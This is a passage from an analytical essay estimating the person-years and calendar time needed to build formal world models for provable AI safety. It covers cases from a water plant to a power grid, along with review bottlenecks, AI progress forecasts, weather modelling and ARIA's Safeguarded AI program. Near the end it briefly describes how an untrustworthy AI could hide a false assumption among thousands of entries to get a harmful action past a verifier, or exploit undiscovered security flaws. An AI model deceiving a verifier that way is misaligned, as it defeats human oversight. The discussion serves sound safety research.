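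We assume these three parts total 2,000 to 10,000 lines. At that size, the closest precedent for the proof is the seL4 kernel, at 6 to 11 person-years for 8,700 lines. We estimate the labor of writing the code with COCOMO, using the organic constants for the low figure and the embedded constants for the high figure. For validation, we assume one to five engineers spend a year testing valves, checking how sensors fail, and measuring how fast chlorine decays at different temperatures.

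| Part | Person-years without AI | Person-years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model, monitor and backup | 0.4–5 | Under 0.5 |
| Proof | 1.4–13 | Under 1.5 |
| Validation | 1–5 | 0.5–5 |
| Total | 3–23 | 0.5–7 |

Proof takes the most effort without AI, but with AI, validation makes up at least 70 percent of the total. If 6 to 20 percent of the model changes each year, upkeep would take at most one or two people, though the plant would always need somebody who understands the model.

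### A regional power grid

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried immediately shifts to other lines. Some of those may overload and disconnect too, and the failures can spread until a whole region loses power. Suppose an AI system advises on which power stations should run, and we want to prove that no single failure can start such a chain.

The choice of property matters a great deal. A region with 5,000 lines and generators has 5,000 possible single failures but about 12.5 million pairs. A computer could check every pair, but the grid might need expensive new lines to survive them all, and the proof would fail until somebody built them.

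Engineers understand the physics of the network well, but the operators and the market are harder to model. A conservative model could let an operator take any action in the control room's manual, or do nothing for fifteen minutes. It could let power companies make any offer that the market rules allow. But if the model lets every company withdraw its power stations at the same moment, no plan is safe. The modelers would have to assume a limit on how much capacity can disappear in an hour, then find evidence for it in past records or get the companies to accept it by contract.

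No past case matches this mixture. The nearest are the weapons codes, which also joined many interacting processes and took at least 120 person-years, and a leading climate model, which took about 1,000. The estimate below uses these two figures as the lower and upper limits for building the model. It assumes that half of the work is writing and half is finding out what to write, such as how the automatic switches on each line behave.

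The low figure for proof assumes that safety depends on a core of only 20,000 lines. The high figure assumes a million lines at seL4's rate of labor per line, with modules independent enough that labor grows in proportion to code size. For validation, the low figure is the 70 person-years spent on the first large reactor risk study, and the high figure assumes that validation takes as much work as building the model.

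| Part | Person-years without AI | Person-years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what to model | 60–500 | 20–500 |
| Writing the model | 60–500 | 0.6–50 |
| Proof | 14–1,300 | 0.1–130 |
| Validation | 70–1,000 | 35–1,000 |
| Total | 200–3,300 | 56–1,700 |

AI lowers both ends of the range, but the high estimate is still about 30 times the low one. The total with AI depends much more on how many facts people have to establish about operators, companies and equipment than on the assumed writing speed. If agents eliminated the labor of writing code and proofs, the high estimate would fall only from 1,700 to 1,500. Upkeep, at the same 6 to 20 percent, would occupy between 3 and 335 people.

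### Every domain in which an AI could cause serious harm

A highly capable AI system might do serious harm through computer networks, biology laboratories, financial markets, weapons or persuading individual people. Some proposals would need a world model that covers all of these.

If there are between 20 and 200 such domains, and each takes as much work to model as the power grid, the total effort with AI is between 1,100 and 335,000 person-years. The high figure is about 300 times the low one, and neither is well supported.

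One reason is that nobody has a complete list of the domains. An AI system more capable than its designers might find a way to cause harm that they hadn't considered, and a proof about the listed domains would not cover it. The domains also affect one another. For example, a cyberattack can cause a blackout, which can close a hospital. Twenty domains have 190 pairs that might interact, and 200 domains have 19,900. The calculation above doesn't include any labor for joining the domains.

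The past cases are poor guides for different reasons. Climate models and weapons codes rest on physics, but there are no comparable equations for how people respond to persuasion. Cyc comes closest in breadth, but nobody could tell how much of everyday life it covered. A team modeling every dangerous domain also couldn't tell whether it was 10 percent or 90 percent finished. Any estimate of the person-years needed is therefore mostly a guess, and multiplying it by a cost per person-year would produce a budget that looks more reliable than it is.

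### Why more people don't buy much speed

The largest version of the grid model would take 1,700 person-years of work, but 1,700 people couldn't finish it in a year because adding people doesn't speed up a project proportionally. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It is named after Fred Brooks, who observed this and who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s.

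Suppose ten people have three months of work left, or 30 person-months, and their manager adds five more people. The newcomers need three months to learn the project, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time while learning. After three months the original ten have done only 22.5 person-months of work. The enlarged team needs another half month to finish, so adding people has delayed the project. If six months of work had been left, adding the same five people would have ended the project half a month earlier. Newcomers help only if they arrive early enough to make up for the time their colleagues spend training them.

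Coordination adds to the cost. A team of 21 has 210 pairs of people who may need to agree on something, and a team of 135 has 9,045. Some work also can't be divided among people, such as waiting for winter to see how a power grid behaves in the cold.

COCOMO's schedule formula, with its organic constants, reflects some of this. For 50 person-years, or 600 person-months, it gives

$$2.5 \times 600^{0.38} \approx 28 \text{ months, or } 2.4 \text{ years,}$$

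with an average team of 21. For 1,000 person-years it gives

$$2.5 \times 12{,}000^{0.38} \approx 89 \text{ months, or } 7.4 \text{ years,}$$

with an average team of 135. Twenty times the labor takes about three times as long.

The figure for 1,000 person-years is an extrapolation, because it uses COCOMO's organic class, which Potok's course slides describe as small to medium projects of a familiar kind. By the same formulas, a project of 1,000 person-years would produce about 3.3 million lines. The embedded constants, meant for harder projects, give a duration of only 4.2 years, because they imply a team of about 240 people. It would be odd to conclude that a harder project with the same labor finishes sooner. The weapons codes suggest the opposite, since they took about eight years when the formula predicts three or four.

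The organic formula, applied to the estimates with AI, gives 5 to 13 months for the water works and 2.5 to 9 years for the grid. If the grid project overran as the weapons codes did, it would take 5 to 18 years.

Brooks's law applies only partly to AI agents. A copy of an agent can start with everything in the original's notes, so nobody has to train it, but people still have to direct the copies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work by mid-August. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

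### Reading a million lines

Some versions of the proposal require human experts to audit the whole model, and that work also takes time. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied developers who recorded their own work in detail. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective. At that pace, a million lines take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{200} = 5{,}000 \text{ hours.}$$

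That is about 3 person-years for each reader, assuming 1,700 working hours a year. This estimate also assumes that people can inspect code all day without losing concentration, which is doubtful.

Reviewers in the study found more than half of the faults in the code but missed many, so one reader isn't enough. If each reader catches half of the remaining faults, four readers would take 12 person-years and leave about 6 percent of the faults. In practice, more would remain because readers tend to miss the same difficult faults.

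Twelve person-years is small compared with the effort the grid model took, and a group of 36 could do the work in four months, but agents can produce a new version of the model much faster than that. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data that the software company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, but the time spent on review rose by 91 percent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and reports that their code had warning signs of security problems no more often than people's code did. The study still concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck, which suggests that the volume of code is more of a problem than its quality.

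Reading code is also different from judging whether it matches the world. Suppose a line in the grid model sets the rate at which a power station can raise its output to 20 megawatts a minute. A reader can confirm within seconds that the units are right and that the number matches the manufacturer's document. To find out whether the station can still do this after fifteen years of wear, someone has to ask the people who run it and perhaps run a test.

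The number of assumptions is a better guide to the effort of this kind of checking than the number of lines of code. If the grid model contains 10,000 facts about equipment, confirming them would take about 45 person-years at one expert-day each, or about 230 at one expert-week each. Either figure is many times the effort of reading the code, and a shorter program with the same 10,000 facts would need just as much checking.

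### When only the coding gets faster

Suppose a project takes ten years, with five years of coding followed by five years of experiments and data collection. AI then makes the coding a hundred times faster and leaves the rest alone. The project now takes

$$\frac{5}{100} + 5 = 5.05 \text{ years.}$$

Making the coding a hundred times faster cuts the total by slightly less than half. Making it a thousand times faster instead would save only another 16 days, while shortening the experiments by a fifth would save a year.

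The result depends on how much of the original time went into coding:

| Coding's share of the ten years | New total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8.02 years | 1.2 times |
| 50 percent | 5.05 years | 2.0 times |
| 90 percent | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |

If the coding and the experiments had run in parallel for five years, faster coding would have saved no time. But the calculation leaves out a benefit of faster coding. A team with a working model from the first month could use it to choose better experiments, and might need fewer of them.

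Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After adopting all three generations of AI tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for users). The gain shrank at each stage in between, which the economists attribute to human work such as reviewing changes.

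They put a number on how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort, an elasticity of 0.25. A simple version of their kind of model shows what that implies. Let *X* be the code going into a stage and *H* the human effort, give the two equal weight (an assumption for this example), and set both to 1 at the start:

$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

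If *X* rises a hundredfold and *H* stays the same, output rises by 26 percent. With unlimited code, it would still rise by only 26 percent. The gain would be larger if developers moved from writing code to reviewing it, or if AI did more of the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

There is less evidence in science. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) sampled about 70,000 papers and found little sign by June that researchers outside AI were producing more. He suggests that human attention may already be fully used, and that the hard sciences have to test things in the physical world. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems, which fits the second explanation because proofs don't require a laboratory.

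### Set against forecasts of AI progress

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its earlier goal of a research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

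If work on the models began in January 2027, the estimates would compare with that date as follows:

| Model | Person-years with AI | Calendar time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment works | 0.5–7 | 5–13 months | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| Regional power grid | 56–1,700 | 2.5–9 years | Mid-2029 to 2036 |
| Every dangerous domain | 1,100–335,000 (mostly a guess) | Unknown | Unknown |

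Even on the high estimate, the model of the water works would be ready before March 2028, unless the team had to wait for a full year of new measurements and then correct it. The grid model would be more than a year late on the low estimate.

Other forecasters expect faster progress than OpenAI's target implies. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

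Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had estimated a 50 percent chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasts have changed a lot since then and could change again.

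Some evidence weighs against the faster dates. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's own charts from November show about eight times as much code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from the same OpenAI data that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running models.

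Past forecasts give a rough way to correct for optimism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. OpenAI's target was 18 months away as of September 2026. If it takes up to three times that long, OpenAI would reach it between March 2028 and March 2031. The low estimate for the grid would fall within that range, and the high one would still come about five years after it.

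These comparisons treat the AI savings as fixed, although the savings should grow if the forecasts are right. An AI system that could do all white-collar work could also interview grid operators, study market records and judge evidence, so dividing validation labor by 2 would understate the savings. But the system would still have to wait for measurements. A team that wanted to observe the grid during one summer peak and one winter peak would need most of a year, however many AI agents it had.

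## Do the figures show that formal world models would come too late?

Many skeptics of formal world models make an argument about time, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To prove that a powerful AI system is safe, people need a formal model of everything it could harm.
2. They have to build that model by hand.
3. Building it by hand takes thousands of person-years, spread over decades.
4. AI powerful enough to be dangerous will arrive sooner.

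If all four statements are true, the models will come too late. Past cases support the claim about labor, since a leading climate model took about 1,000 person-years and Cyc took about 2,000 without covering common sense. Current forecasts of AI progress support the claim about timing. The other two statements are weaker, because a proof about a water treatment plant needs a model of the plant rather than the whole world, and AI agents already write much of the code and proof that people used to write.

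The figures are therefore strong evidence that a single model of everything would come too late, but almost no evidence that a model of one plant would. Most of the disagreement is about domains whose scope falls between these two.

### The bitter lesson

Some skeptics add that a hand-built model wouldn't be worth the wait. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods using far more computing repeatedly overtook programs built on researchers' own understanding of a subject. Building in that understanding helped at first, he wrote, but progress then leveled off. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton described similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition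 and computer vision.

Sutton's essay is about which methods perform best in the long run. He doesn't discuss safety proofs, and he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. He recommends two general methods, learning and search, and looking for a proof is a kind of search. An AI system that looks for proofs about a formal model therefore follows his advice for that part of the work.

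A world model used for safety also has a different job from the programs in Sutton's examples. A chess referee doesn't have to play as well as the champion. A short program can reject illegal moves by any player, however strong, because the rules of chess fit on a few pages. If safety were as easy to check as the legality of a chess move, a small hand-written model would be enough.

But a referee who had to reject every *losing* move would need to understand the game about as well as the champion does. Many kinds of harm are more like losing than like breaking a rule. Whether a new drug or trading strategy does damage depends on a long chain of consequences, and a model that can trace them may have to be nearly as capable as the AI system it checks. In those cases, Sutton's lesson is a serious problem for hand-built models.

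### Cheaper than a particle collider

In 2023, people who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple reported that he expected the world model to be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. AI systems would help extract the necessary knowledge from about two million scientific papers. The final stage was scheduled to begin by 2029. One commenter guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6.

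CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, put the cost of the accelerator at about 4.6 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $4.5 billion at the exchange rates of 2010. At the $150,000 per person-year that Easterbrook assumed for climate modelers, this buys

$$\frac{\$4{,}500{,}000{,}000}{\$150{,}000} = 30{,}000 \text{ person-years.}$$

That is enough for 30 leading climate models or 15 Cycs, and about nine times the high estimate for the regional power grid without AI. But some of the money would have to go to computing. In Easterbrook's estimate, computing cost more than salaries, and the same split here would leave about 13,000 person-years of labor.

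On cost alone, Dalrymple's comparison is reasonable for a large collection of separate domain models. Nobody can say whether it is reasonable for models covering every domain in which an AI could cause serious harm, because the estimate of the labor required ranges from 1,100 to 335,000 person-years.

The comparison is much less reassuring about time. CERN's member states approved the collider in December 1994, and the first beam went around it in September 2008, almost fourteen years later. COCOMO's organic schedule formula gives 27 years for 30,000 person-years of work, with an average team of about 1,100 people. The formula is based on far smaller projects, so this is only a rough indication, but the world model could easily cost less than the collider and still arrive decades late. CERN's engineers could also tell from their design when they were finished, and nobody has such a design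 for a model of the world.

In 2023, supporters of the plan also pointed to *Microsoft Flight Simulator*, a game people had already built that reproduces much of the planet. They thought AI would soon be able to write such games quickly, and that a detailed world model would be only a bit harder. But unlike a game, which has to look right to a player, a simulation used for safety has to be accurate in the cases that matter. The F-35 program had a working simulator in 2020 but needed three more years before the Pentagon's testers would accept it for 64 trials of one aircraft.

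### One computer and its unknown flaws

One objection from 2023 uses an example that seems tiny, guaranteeing that a computer's screen always shows which programs are running. An AI system could break this guarantee by exploiting an undiscovered security flaw. It seems that either the world model would have to include every such flaw in the machine, or somebody would have to verify all the machine's software and hardware. If one screen requires that much work, a budget the size of the collider's may be too small for larger domains.

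A conservative model can be built without knowing the flaws. It lists actions that people have shown to be harmless, and the verifier rejects every other action as a possible attack, even if it wouldn't have exploited a flaw. Such a model takes little work to build, but the AI system loses most of its usefulness if the list is short. For example, the system couldn't install a new program until somebody had analyzed that program.

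The alternative is to remove the flaws. In 2023 that looked hopeless for anything much larger than the seL4 kernel, but it looks far less so now. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about the security of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the company Theorem, also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs deal with the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on trusting a compiler.

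The following month, Google DeepMind's agents did something similar for Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof about Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to individual machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and reports that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the rest of Signal's code library.

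The people who verified seL4 produced about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, three million lines would take 200 person-years and 6.5 million would take 433. Agents may write much longer proofs than people would, so these numbers probably overstate the labor saved, but the saving is clearly large.

These proofs cover selected properties of a small part of the tens of millions of lines of code that an ordinary computer runs. They also assume that the processor works as described. But the "too late" argument has weakened most for software, because the rules of the domain are already written down and a computer can check every step.

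### Viruses, brains and readers

Biology and human behavior have no such set of rules. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a defense against AI threats, made this point in 2024. He accepts that verification works for software. For example, engineers used it on a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. But the proof covered the logic of the computer's design, not the landing, and by one analysis software faults account for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission failing.

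Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve human bodies and minds, which are far too complex to model. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

He also doubts that anyone could collect the starting data. A map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a complete brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and someone would have to correct its errors.

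Defenders reply that a safety proof only has to show that a virus can't get into a human cell, not predict everything it does to a body, which would be impossible. One could pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that makes 30,000 small problems.

This shortcut would make the test less useful, because it would also reject gene therapies that have to enter cells to work. The test would be harder to trust, too. The interaction takes place on a patch of cell membrane perhaps 200 nanometers across, and a specialist in quantum chemistry noted in the same debate that accurately simulating a cube 1 nanometer wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A patch 10 nanometers thick contains about 300,000 times as much material as that cube, so researchers would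 have to use rougher approximations and then prove a limit on the error. A DNA sequence can also do harm without entering cells as a virus, for instance if it codes for a toxin.

Another proposal is for machines that make DNA to refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by a safety board. The formal model would then need almost no biology, because it would only have to describe the machine and the lock that enforces the list. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, so its members would do most of the difficult work, and researchers would have to wait for their decisions.

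Human behavior is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. So they prefer to leave behavior unspecified, as the water tank model does with outflow. How much this limits what can be proved depends on what the people in the model can do. A grid operator with a dozen switches has few enough options that a verifier can check them all. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer might do almost anything afterwards, and no answer can be proved safe if the model allows for that.

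Defenders of the approach concede that it doesn't suit chatbots and recommend it for power grids, supply chains and other domains with well-understood rules. Critics find this frustrating, because the same defenders cite the dangers of highly capable general AI to explain why proofs are necessary. The complaint seems fair, since a proof about an AI system that runs a grid doesn't stop a different AI system from manipulating people. Defenders can answer that a secure grid limits the damage the other system could do, but that is a more modest goal than making powerful AI safe in general.

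Dickson also asks how buyers could know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Someone could have added a back door, or a part could be defective. Ammann lists this among the problems the British program still has to solve, since people who didn't produce a proof need a good reason to believe it applies to their system. Regular inspections would help, but they would add labor that the estimates for the water works and the grid don't include.

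### If the world is too complex to predict

A more radical objection is that nobody could ever build an accurate enough world model, because small disturbances grow into large ones and make the future unpredictable. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include estimates of its uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. The guarantee is then weaker but accurately reflects that uncertainty.

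They also argue that an AI system can only be dangerous in the way people fear if it can make complicated plans that reliably work. If reliable plans are possible, then so is reliable prediction. That is a good reply to the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle, but it gives little reason to think they would be ready in time. The dangerous system's knowledge might exist only as billions of numbers that nobody can read, and people might not get a readable version until long after the system starts making plans.

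Finally, they note that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true, but writing assumptions down is the work that took climate modelers and Cyc's staff so long. A company that tests its AI system and releases it also makes assumptions, but it doesn't have to work out what they are.

### Letting AI write the model

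The "too late" argument depends on people building the models by hand, which Dalrymple and colleagues never proposed for the hardest ones. They concede that AI may have to write models of systems as complex as the world economy, with people auditing them.

In their ranking of world models by safety, a fully manual model would reach Level 4 or 5, while one written by a language model would reach Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. To keep such models readable, they suggest favoring theories that software can translate into ordinary language and back with little change. This would filter out theories that nobody can explain, but not wrong theories that are easy to explain.

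Dickson argues that turning scientific knowledge into formal models is so difficult that AI may not manage it until it is as capable as human experts, and that by then the danger will already have arrived. Some supporters of formal verification have admitted to the same worry.

AI agents have since ported an ocean model, written most of a new Earth system model and produced millions of lines of proof, all before anyone had an AI system that could take over all research. AI help with writing code and proofs therefore came in time. It is less clear whether AI will learn to establish new facts about people and institutions before it becomes dangerous. Establishing such facts made up most of the remaining labor in the estimate for the power grid.

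The AI that writes the model may also be untrustworthy. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof even from a hostile source, but no program can do the same for a false assumption about how fast a drug breaks down in the liver. An AI system trying to get a harmful action approved could hide one such error among thousands of correct entries. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and leaves open whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

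Her program is funding tools that would make audits easier by showing people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could supervise many more agents. If the tools work well, auditing could take much less than the 45 to 230 person-years estimated for checking 10,000 facts about a grid. But part of that time goes into visits and measurements, which software can't replace.

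### What happened in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between hand-built and learned models. Physicists and programmers had been improving hand-built forecast models for decades when Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on past weather. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared GraphCast with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main model, which many meteorologists considered the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine.

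The GraphCast paper has 18 authors. If all of them had worked on the model full time for two years, the total would be 36 person-years, not much more than the 27 that E3SM's team spent rewriting an existing atmosphere model in C++. GraphCast's accuracy and the labor it took are what one would expect from Sutton's essay.

However, the small team could not have done it without the hand-built models. GraphCast learned from 39 years of a data set called ERA5. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, especially in the early years, so the European Centre fills them by combining the observations with short forecasts from its physics-based model. GraphCast also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way. The labor of building GraphCast therefore includes the decades of work on the older model.

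This dependence may not last. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental model from the European Centre that learns directly from observations. In February 2025 the Centre began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, but it kept running the physics-based model alongside it.

A learned model is less reliable about events unlike those in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest tropical storms from a model's training data. When they tested the model on storms of the highest category, it forecast much weaker ones. It did better if the training data included strong storms from a different ocean, so it could apply what it had learned in one place to another but couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. This is a serious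 weakness for safety, because a powerful AI system might propose actions that nobody has ever tried.

Nobody can read GraphCast either. It consists of about 37 million learned numbers, which puts it at Level 1 in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues. Researchers can prove some things about such networks directly. The best methods could handle about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022. But such a proof only establishes what the network will predict, so researchers still have to check whether the prediction is right.

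A compromise is to keep the well-understood physics and learn the rest. The model in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* solves the equations of motion with ordinary code and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and other small-scale processes. Its forecasts are competitive with those of the best physics-based models, and it can simulate decades of climate, but it doesn't extrapolate to climates very different from today's. A formal world model could have the same structure, with exact rules for the known part and wide, tested bounds around the learned part. The verifier can approve fewer actions if those bounds have to be wider.

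Few other domains could repeat even this much. The atmosphere follows fixed laws, thousands of instruments measure it every hour, and every forecast can be checked within days. There is no comparable record of how people respond to persuasion.

### What ARIA's program did

ARIA, the British funding agency, set out to build the necessary tools with a budget of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $77 million, a sixtieth of the collider's cost and enough to pay for about 500 person-years at Easterbrook's rate. The budget was too small to model the world, and the program didn't try to. The program began in mid-2024 with three parts: a language and tools for formal models, specialized AI to use them, and trials in physical industries.

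The program canceled the second part in November 2025. In the interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple said he had come to expect that he would probably choose none of the teams applying to develop the specialized AI, because general models would soon have the needed abilities. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

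ARIA next changed its industrial trials. It had planned a second round of projects that would use AI to control physical systems with proofs of safety, to show companies a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple as director, explains on the program's page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The program dropped the second round and shifted its applications work mainly to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

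In the May 2026 plan, Ammann gives a second reason for the new direction. The original program aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. International agreement on this has become less likely to come in time, so the program now aims to make society more resilient to AI without a gatekeeper. It still plans to support models of grids, medicine and the climate as the tools mature, but it is due to end in late 2027.

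By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as closed and at least eleven as still active. The projects are mainly meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models. Funding for cybersecurity projects was still open. The program has not yet announced a verified system on the scale of the Signal proof.

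In 2025, Dalrymple suggested that AI companies might use ARIA's tools to verify a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. A year later, DeepMind verified its part of Signal in Lean, a proof language that already existed. Dalrymple had correctly predicted that general AI would soon be good at this work, and it improved fast enough that the companies didn't need to wait for ARIA's tools.

ARIA's decisions lend some support to the "too late" argument. The people with the most reason to believe in formal world models concluded that events were moving too fast for their original plan, and they put most of their remaining effort into software, where much of the world model already exists as code.
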